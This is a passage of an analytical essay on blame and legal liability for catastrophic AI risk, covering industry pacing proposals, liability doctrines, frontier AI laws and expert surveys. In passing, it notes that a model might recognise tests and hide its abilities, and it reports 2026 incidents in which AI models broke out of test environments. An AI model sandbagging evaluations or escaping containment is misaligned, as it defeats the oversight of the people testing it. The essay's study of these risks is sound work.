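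Marks's remark about seniority matters for blame because, if he is right, more senior people know more about the danger as well as having more control. Junior engineers may know less about the danger, and they can do little about a training schedule, which executives have great power to change.

### Amodei's answer

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), Amodei responded to the criticism by telling CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. He said that would also make a disaster much more likely.

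But days after Coxon resigned, he called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the summer's incidents suggested to him that more capable systems with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
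2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to the proposal.

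Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If so, there is a strong case for slowing down even if only people now alive count. Suppose that AI would, as soon as it arrived, prevent all deaths, which Bostrom puts at about 62 million a year. A year's delay would then result in 62 million deaths, but each percentage point it took off the risk of extinction would save 80 million lives in expectation. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.8 points. With the higher death rate in Bostrom's model, 1 in 40 a year, a developer facing a 10 percent risk would need a reduction of a little over 2 points. A developer who thinks that a year of safety work would cut a 10 percent risk by a quarter, or 2.5 points, should therefore want to wait at either death rate.

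This calculation supports a slowdown that actually gains the world a year. If only one company stops, the world may gain much less time, which is why Amodei wants coordination.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect the leading company's position, so people outside the company should decide how strict it is and when it ends. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make the proposal wrong, however, and Amodei did ask for government involvement. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* represents the simpler position that a company with such beliefs about its product should not make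 it.

Amodei answered that kind of objection in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and that it can be very small with the right choices. He therefore rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits are so large. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

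Amodei is right that developers can change the risk, whereas the director of the test run cannot change the one-in-a-million chance. But an estimate such as 10 to 25 percent presumably already allows for the choices that companies and governments are likely to make. A driver who says that the danger depends on how one drives has not shown that the car is safe at its present speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's promise to stop has a similar weakness. A company that relies on the replaceability argument should state the condition under which it would stop, and Amodei does, but his condition is a change in the company's own beliefs, which nobody outside can check.

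### Why the companies continue

In 2025, Häggström asked why companies keep building a technology that their own leaders consider so dangerous. He ruled out ignorance, since Altman and Amodei had both spoken openly about the risk, and suggested four explanations that could all be true at once. The table lists each explanation with some of the evidence for it and what would make it a justification.

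| Explanation | Evidence | What would justify going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else will build it anyway | Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible" | Proof that taking part lowers the total risk |
| Humanity needs this company to build it first | Distrust of DeepMind helped to inspire OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI, according to Häggström | Proof that the company is safer and that its lead does not speed up the others |
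| The staff believe they can handle the danger | Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely | A safety case that outsiders can check |
| The market rewards speed | Nolan reports possible valuations of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic and over $1 trillion for OpenAI | Nothing, since private profit cannot justify risking everyone's life |

Häggström warns that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. He compares companies that act on the first and last of these motives to people who never cooperate in a situation where everyone would be better off if all cooperated.

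His list leaves out an important motive, the benefits of the technology. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A person who believes this has a reason to keep developing AI that is unrelated to rivals or money. Whether that reason is good enough depends on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

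The second explanation has an awkward history, because each company founded out of distrust also added a competitor. 凤凰网 reports that Coxon accuses Anthropic of largely starting the latest race, to build AI that improves itself, because its leaders thought the race was inevitable. He says OpenAI dropped side projects such as its video generator Sora to keep up. He also thinks Anthropic's leaders distrust the American and Chinese governments too much to believe that negotiations could work. He concludes that a company should stay out of a race even if it is inevitable.

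That conclusion also requires that joining makes things worse, which Coxon's remark about OpenAI is meant to show. The remark is one former employee's account, and OpenAI may have had other reasons. But Amodei grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks a "Race to the Top" more than makes up for this, because rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers. As evidence, he says that new recruits told the companies they had turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies nearly always became more interested in it. This suggests that good practices spread, but it does not show that they have lowered the risk by more than the faster race has raised it.

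### Whether it is wrong to work there

In an online discussion in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued for morally stigmatising people who work at companies trying to build superintelligence. He said that if critics accuse the industry of recklessly endangering everybody's children but refuse to condemn the people doing it, the public will conclude that the critics do not mean it. He wanted to denounce these employees as evil and ostracise them, and later offer them a way back if they exposed what their employers were doing.

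Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic on making models more capable, disagreed. Thomas wrote that most employees are either principled people trying to do good or ordinary people with a vague story about doing so. In Thomas's view, taking such a job shows less bad character than working for a tobacco company, even if the effects could be much worse, because most AI workers do not believe their work does such harm. Thomas would condemn only specific acts, such as breaking commitments or hiding one's real beliefs to win favour.

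Miller replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. This compares actual deaths with possible ones, but the figure for superintelligence is still higher when weighted by probability. A 10 percent risk over ten years means 800 million expected deaths, against about 80 million from tobacco. Neither comparison addresses Thomas's point, which was about what the workers believe.

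Others in the discussion objected that a mistaken belief does not remove all responsibility. Someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud ought to help repair the damage, even if they didn't know about the fraud. Thomas accepted that one could reasonably accuse many AI employees of negligence or wilful ignorance, which he called a serious but common human failing. Another participant supported calling the work evil but not the person doing it, because calling someone evil makes it harder for them to change their mind and leave.

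Thomas believes that working at Anthropic lowers the risk of extinction on balance, but gives about a 25 percent chance that it is a terrible mistake and immensely harmful. Whether those odds justify the job depends on two quantities that Thomas did not give. Let *g* be the amount by which the work lowers the risk if Thomas is right, and *h* the amount by which it raises the risk if Thomas is wrong. The work lowers the risk on average only if

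0.75 × *g* > 0.25 × *h*

so the harm must be less than three times the benefit. If speeding up AI could do much more damage than one careful company can prevent, then Thomas should leave despite being 75 percent confident. People who believe in rights against risk would add that the other 8 billion have not agreed to the bet.

Miller's case for stigma also depends on whether stigma works. An alignment researcher at OpenAI told him that it would not, and that comparisons with Nazis made people like himself less willing to engage with critics. One person's reaction is weak evidence, and people seldom admit that shame would influence them. But the case for blaming someone merely for working at a company like OpenAI is also weak, because employees differ so much in their beliefs, their work and what they could stop. The case for blame is strongest against someone who thinks the danger is great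 and could reduce it but does not.

### What outside reviewers can verify

Most of what the public knows about the safety of AI systems comes from the companies that make them. The companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make weapons, and their own rules make a model's release depend on the results.

Häggström gives three reasons why passing such tests does not show that a model is safe. No finite set of tests can cover every situation the model will meet in public use. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model to test it, so some of the danger comes before the results. The break-outs of summer 2026 happened during tests, which supports his third point.

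Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes nine times in ten, and that a dangerous one passes six times in ten because it often hides its abilities. Someone who began with even odds should then be only 60 percent confident that a model that has passed is safe:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would see more than outsiders who have only the test results. He says they would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. He names METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as an example, and compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. They may be able to tell the public whether the company is keeping its promises,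 but they cannot confirm that it will be able to control a superintelligence while, as Hubinger says, it has no plan for aligning one. Access to the company also does not by itself give them the power to stop a training run.

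## How law and regulation assign responsibility for unlikely disasters

Unlike outside evaluators, courts can make a company pay for harm or order it to stop, and regulators can fine it or refuse it a permit. But judges and legislators designed most of these powers for accidents that leave survivors who can sue and a defendant who can pay.

### Carroll Towing and the cost of precautions

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. The federal judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury and the burden of adequate precautions. In symbols, leaving out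 a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of the accident multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving the barges.

At $10 million per life, the figure that American agencies use, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $80 quadrillion. The expected loss from the test run is therefore

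0.000001 × $80,000,000,000,000,000 = $80,000,000,000

or $80 billion. Never starting the machine would remove the risk, but 10,000 people would die, at a cost of $100 billion. The burden is greater than the expected loss, so the director is not negligent. This is the expected-value argument again, with 10,000 lives against 8,000, and the value per life cancels out.

Hand's test is stricter about smaller precautions. If waiting a year would halve the risk, it would prevent $40 billion of expected loss. The burden of waiting would be $10 billion, for the 1,000 people who would die in the meantime. Because that burden is smaller than the loss prevented, a director who could wait but starts the machine now is negligent under the test.

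When the benefit is money or knowledge, the value per life can decide the case. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) uses Judge Richard Posner's calculation for the Brookhaven collider as an example. Posner assumed a one-in-a-million risk over ten years, benefits of $2.1 billion and costs of $1.7 billion. He valued each life at only $50,000 and the loss of humanity, after allowing for future people and discounting, at $500 trillion. The risk then costs $500 million, leaving the collider with a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value per life to $35,000, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

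| How to value the loss of humanity | Total loss | Cost of a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 per life, adjusted as Posner did | $180 trillion | $180 million |
| $50,000 per life, Posner's figure | $500 trillion | $500 million |
| $5 million per life, 6 billion people | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
| $129,000 per year of life, for 5 billion years | $3.87 septillion | $3.87 quintillion |

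Posner chose a low value for a life because he thought people demand disproportionately little money to accept a very small risk. Johnson replies that a death is just as bad however unlikely it was. He seems right, and the $5 million that economists infer from the wages of dangerous jobs is a better figure. At that value, the expected loss from the risk Posner assumed would far exceed the collider's benefits. Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis sheds little light on such a case. That conclusion is too sweeping for the test run, where the numbers are given, but it is a fair warning to a court that has to guess them.

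### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous however carefully people carry them out, such as blasting with dynamite. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in Noema that courts should also apply it to the development of the most capable AI models.

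The two rules give different results for the machine that causes separate deaths. A director who took every precaution worth its cost would owe the 8,000 bereaved families nothing under Hand's test, but the laboratory would owe them $80 billion under strict liability. Under strict liability, the court also wouldn't have to decide which precautions were reasonable, for which it would otherwise rely heavily on the laboratory's own engineers.

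The rule fits the widespread belief that people who endanger others for their own benefit should bear the cost, but it can also deter worthwhile projects. If the laboratory could charge its patients only $50 billion, it would leave the machine off to avoid an $80 billion bill, even though the 10,000 lives it could save are worth $100 billion.

### When nobody can pay

For the test run, the choice between negligence and strict liability makes no practical difference, because the run will either injure nobody or leave no court to hear a claim. Johnson adds that American common law gives no damages for death itself, only for harms such as the victim's suffering before death or the family's losses. Someone who instantly kills a person with no family may therefore owe no damages. The rule reflects the purpose of damages, which is to compensate people who are still alive, and does not imply that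 such a killing is harmless.

Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent disasters whose damages they could not pay, including disasters far smaller than human extinction. Weil's *Noema* essay gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion, more than any company could pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of such an accident. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk.

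A company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe it causes, and compulsory insurance partly solves this problem. The company pays premiums every year, before any accident, and the insurer has a reason to inspect the company's work because it would have to pay claims. But insurers also have limited money, and they have no accident records to help them set premiums for a new kind of catastrophe.

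The United States limited liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, after companies said they would not build reactors if they faced unlimited liability. Under the current rules, the operator of a large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators' liability ends there, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. In return for this limit, the operator gives up most of its defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

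Pooling gives each operator a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but the cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any loss above it. At $10 million per life, an accident that killed 10,000 people would cost $100 billion, and the pool would cover about a sixth of that. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the cap as a reasonable way for Congress to encourage nuclear power, but the ruling did not settle whether the arrangement was fair to people living near reactors.

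### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of an uninsurable disaster when they cause smaller accidents. Courts would add punitive damages to the compensation a developer owes when an accident is small enough to compensate but comes from the same kind of failure that could cause a catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

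Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 1-in-100 chance of a related accident that does $200 million of damage. If the court can collect only after the smaller accident, the punitive damages have to be

$10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion

so that a 1-in-100 chance of paying them costs the developer $10 million on average. The developer then has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing the larger disaster. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI models broke out of their test environments, are the kind of event that might qualify if they caused damage.

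The method works less well for extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected cost of $80 billion, so the punitive damages would have to be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The $8 trillion award would be 40,000 times the compensation, compared with five times for the $1 billion award. A court setting the damages would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened, so Weil wants technical researchers to help.

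Weil would combine these damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he acknowledges two gaps. Some disasters may happen without smaller accidents as a warning. Liability also misses much of the danger in a race, because courts cannot sensibly hold one laboratory liable for harm its rivals cause when its progress pushes them to hurry.

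### Asking a court to stop the machine

When damages cannot deter people from creating a risk, the law has to act before the harm occurs. Courts can issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop, but they seldom do so against mere carelessness. As Johnson explains, a person can drive negligently all day without wronging anyone under civil law if nobody is hurt. Legislators usually deal with such dangers through safety rules and the police.

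One exception is a 1946 Kentucky case in which a railway sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that supported a mountainside above its tracks. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would kill people only if it happened as a train was passing. The appeals court reversed the decision, declaring that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this is as unworkable as Jonas's ban on wagering humanity's existence, since running trains also risks lives. A New York court was more practical in 1892, when it refused to stop a builder from blasting rock, reasoning that a general ban on blasting would end all public improvements.

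Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty protects CERN from lawsuits there. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in an email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American government, which had helped fund the collider, for not producing an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the dispute concerned "more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case in 2008 because the government's part in the project was too small for the environmental law to apply.

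Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected another complaint in 2010, holding that a complainant must explain coherently how the experiment could cause the alleged danger, even if that danger is to the whole Earth. A similar requirement answers the claim that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Without one, anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster.

Johnson considers what an American judge should do if a lawsuit to stop a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth got past the procedural obstacles. Under one common test, a court may grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial, if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. The loss of the Earth outweighs any delay to physics, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge cannot check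 the physics, and the experts who are able to check it usually have careers that depend on it.

He therefore suggests that the court examine how likely the safety argument is to be wrong, by looking for four kinds of weakness:

1. The underlying theory may be defective, especially if it is new and changing.
2. The scientists may have made mistakes in their data, calculations or assumptions.
3. Groupthink or an institution's culture may have led honest people to overlook a danger.
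4. The people who assessed the risk may have had an interest in the answer.

Johnson notes that between 1999 and 2008 physicists twice changed their main reason for dismissing the danger from black holes. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable collider could make one. After theorists showed that the LHC might, physicists argued that any black hole would evaporate, and later they turned to evidence from dense stars. Johnson also raises conflicts of interest, observing that a drug company could never rely on a safety panel made up of its own employees. He takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC.

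His method lets a judge estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed, which is one of the quantities in the formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. It does not estimate the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Much new science would also look suspicious on at least one of the four counts. The method therefore seems better suited to ordering an independent review than to banning an experiment permanently. If a court suspended the machine in the test run for such a review, people would die because of the delay, but the court could keep the review short.

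### Crimes of endangerment

Criminal law, unlike most civil law, punishes some risks that cause no harm. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have followed, makes it an offence, known as reckless endangerment, to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend commits it even if the gun does not fire. Legislators have thus accepted that imposing a risk can be wrong in itself, although the offence does not show how small a risk can be wrong.

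Under the code, a reckless person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. The director has read the safety report, so awareness is easy to prove. A one-in-a-million risk to one person hardly seems substantial, but it seems much larger if the court considers the risk to all 8 billion people together. The prosecutor would still have to show that saving 10,000 people did not justify the risk. An AI executive who publicly put the risk of extinction at 10 percent could hardly deny that it was substantial, but could still argue that the benefits justified it or that most of the risk came from other companies. A conviction would carry a light penalty because the code makes the offence a misdemeanour.

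In 2017 the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed an international crime of "postericide", which a person would commit through intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction of humanity. A court could convict even if extinction did not follow. Existing international crimes do not cover this conduct well. Genocide, for example, requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a careless director has no such intention.

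The proposed crime of postericide would make individuals answerable, which suits a danger whose damage no company could pay for. But a charge of recklessness depends on whether the risk was justified, and countries would have to agree on which risks are justified before they could define the crime clearly. The International Criminal Court would be the obvious place to try it, but the United States, China and Russia are not members.

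### Numerical limits

Regulators of older technologies have put figures on the risks they will accept. The table gives three well-known limits.

| Regulator | Event | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Serious damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | A small addition to neighbours' existing risks |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | One kind of catastrophic system failure in an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Past accident rates |
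| UK Health and Safety Executive | An industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year | The risk people had tolerated around the plants at Canvey Island |

The reactor limit supports a broader goal that the commission adopted in 1986. Living near a nuclear plant should not raise a person's existing risk of dying in an accident, or of dying of cancer, by more than 0.1 percent. The commission can accept a fairly high limit for core damage because such damage need not kill anyone. A containment building may hold the radiation in, as it largely did at Three Mile Island in 1979. If all of America's roughly 95 reactors were exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one damaged core in 40 years would be about 32 percent.

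The aircraft limit came from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Engineers assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 kinds of system failure that could destroy it. To keep the total at the existing level, each could have a probability of at most

0.0000001 / 100 = 0.000000001

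or one in a billion per hour. This deals with the problem of adding up small risks, because the regulator sets a total first and then divides it among the parts. No single fault may cause a catastrophe either, however unlikely that fault is.

All three limits are based on risks that people were already living with. They reflect what a society has tolerated, which may differ from what it would accept after discussion, and no such record exists for extinction. The British limit allows an expected 0.01 deaths a year. For a risk of killing all 8 billion people to meet that limit, its probability could be no higher than 1 in 800 billion a year. The test run's one-in-a-million chance is 800,000 times higher. This comparison stretches the limit far beyond its purpose and ignores the people whom the machine would save, but it suggests that one in a million would look high to a regulator used to industrial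 accidents. Neither the frontier AI laws nor the American policy on dangerous pathogens sets a comparable numerical limit.

### Frontier AI law in December 2026

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law specifically about the safety of frontier AI. The law's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

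The law's main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger to the authorities. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, or a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company.

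New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. Legislators first set these penalties at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's legislature also cut its maximum from $10 million. The reductions probably reflect what legislators could agree on, and are poor evidence of how seriously anyone should judge the conduct.

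Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits of companies' safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the only American law of its kind. Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety plan, but this is useful only if the plan is good.

The European Union's AI Act applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Providers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that could be $600 million. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident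 Reporting* says the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain, and that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

| Measure | Status | Who is answerable | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The company | Publishing a safety plan, following it and reporting incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The company | Much the same, with faster reporting |
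| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | The company | Independent safety audits |
| EU AI Act | In force | The company | Assessing and reducing systemic risk |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The company | Safety duties, with a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposed in 2026 | The company, if it was reckless or acted intentionally | Critical harms |

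An early version of the vetoed California bill came closest to making an executive personally answerable. The April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. The crime would have been lying about compliance, not taking an unjustified risk. Legislators removed the threat of perjury that August, so the bill that Newsom vetoed required only a signed statement, backed by civil penalties. But an executive who must sign such a statement still has a strong reason to ask what the engineers know.

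### Bills to limit or extend liability

Illinois legislators also considered SB 3444, a bill that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" unless the developers caused them intentionally or recklessly. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a *Wired* report that OpenAI supported the bill. According to that report, the harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The bill also required a public safety plan. Experts told *Fortune* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

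Under the bill, liability would depend on whether a developer was reckless or only negligent. A developer that negligently killed 99 people could still be liable, while one that negligently killed 100 could escape liability. A company might fairly ask for protection from claims that would bankrupt it, as nuclear operators did. But the Price-Anderson Act gave victims a guaranteed fund in exchange for capping the operators' liability, whereas a safety plan does not compensate victims.

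Most proposals in Congress would increase AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over defects. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Other senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

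Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block some AI models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would allow this only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Blocking a model addresses the main weakness of liability because it can happen before anyone is harmed. How well this power worked would depend on how probable the harm had to be and who had to prove it.

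### Public positions and private duties

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act, she complained that the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The federal government has opposed state regulation because it fears that state laws would slow AI development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

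In SB 53, California's legislature said it wanted more transparency, but added that safety would also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence.

The legislature recognised a duty of care that its own penalties do not fully enforce. A company could in principle obey every rule in SB 53 while releasing a model it believed had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, as long as its published plan allowed this and it described the risk honestly. Its executives would still owe the people they endangered a justification for the risk.

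## Surveys and experiments on how people judge risk and blame

Experts on AI risk expect as much from governments as from companies, although most duties in the frontier AI laws fall on companies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

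### Whom experts hold responsible

The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 on most of them. Members of the public usually received only 2 or 3, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable.

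Developers and governments can both score so high because the experts rated each actor separately instead of dividing a fixed total among them. This fits Michael Zimmerman's point that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. The experts evidently did not think that a company has less to do because a regulator oversees it, or vice versa.

These ratings concern forward-looking responsibility, meaning duties before any harm has occurred, so they do not show whether people would blame a developer less for a disaster that a regulator had also failed to prevent. Each rating combines how far an actor ought to take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and how much it contributes to the harm. The study did not separate these reasons, so a developer might score 5 for creating the danger and a regulator might score 5 for having the power to forbid it.

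Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, it can end up belonging to none of them, which they call an "accountability sink". They also fear that developers and governments could fail together. A company that slows down loses ground to its rivals, and the same competition tempts companies to press governments for weaker rules.

The experts' probabilities warrant more caution than their ratings. On average, they saw a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, would cause a catastrophe within five years under existing practices, and a 12 percent chance if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. But a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to something like democracy would each count as a catastrophe. At $10 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so these figures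 are not estimates of the chance of mass death. Some of the experts also nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

### What AI researchers expect

The latest published survey in the main series on AI researchers' expectations dates from 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Some very high answers raised the mean. AI Impacts, which runs the series, conducted another survey in 2024,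 but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

If disempowerment is as bad as death, a 5 percent chance of it amounts to 400 million expected deaths, 50,000 times as many as for the test run. That 5 percent is still well below the estimates that Hubinger, Irving and Turner gave in 2026.

Answers to the 2022 survey depended heavily on the wording. The median was 5 percent for the same question, but 10 percent when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, and answers that double for that reason are not precise estimates.

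The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to the 2023 survey, but he refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions already assume the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Only about one in seven invited researchers took part, so the results depend partly on who chose to answer. An extreme case of self-selection is the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, whose median answer to a similar question was around 50 percent.

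Concern also seems to vary with knowledge of the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. The 5 percent figure does not represent a consensus, since answers to the 2023 question ranged from 0 to 100 percent, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes.

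### What risk the public would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, by contrast, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60 would justify any risk below 33 percent. The survey result gives some support to Häggström's guess that the average person would refuse a 1 percent risk for a chance of living to 1,000, although the survey offered a smaller reward and half of the respondents did not refuse.

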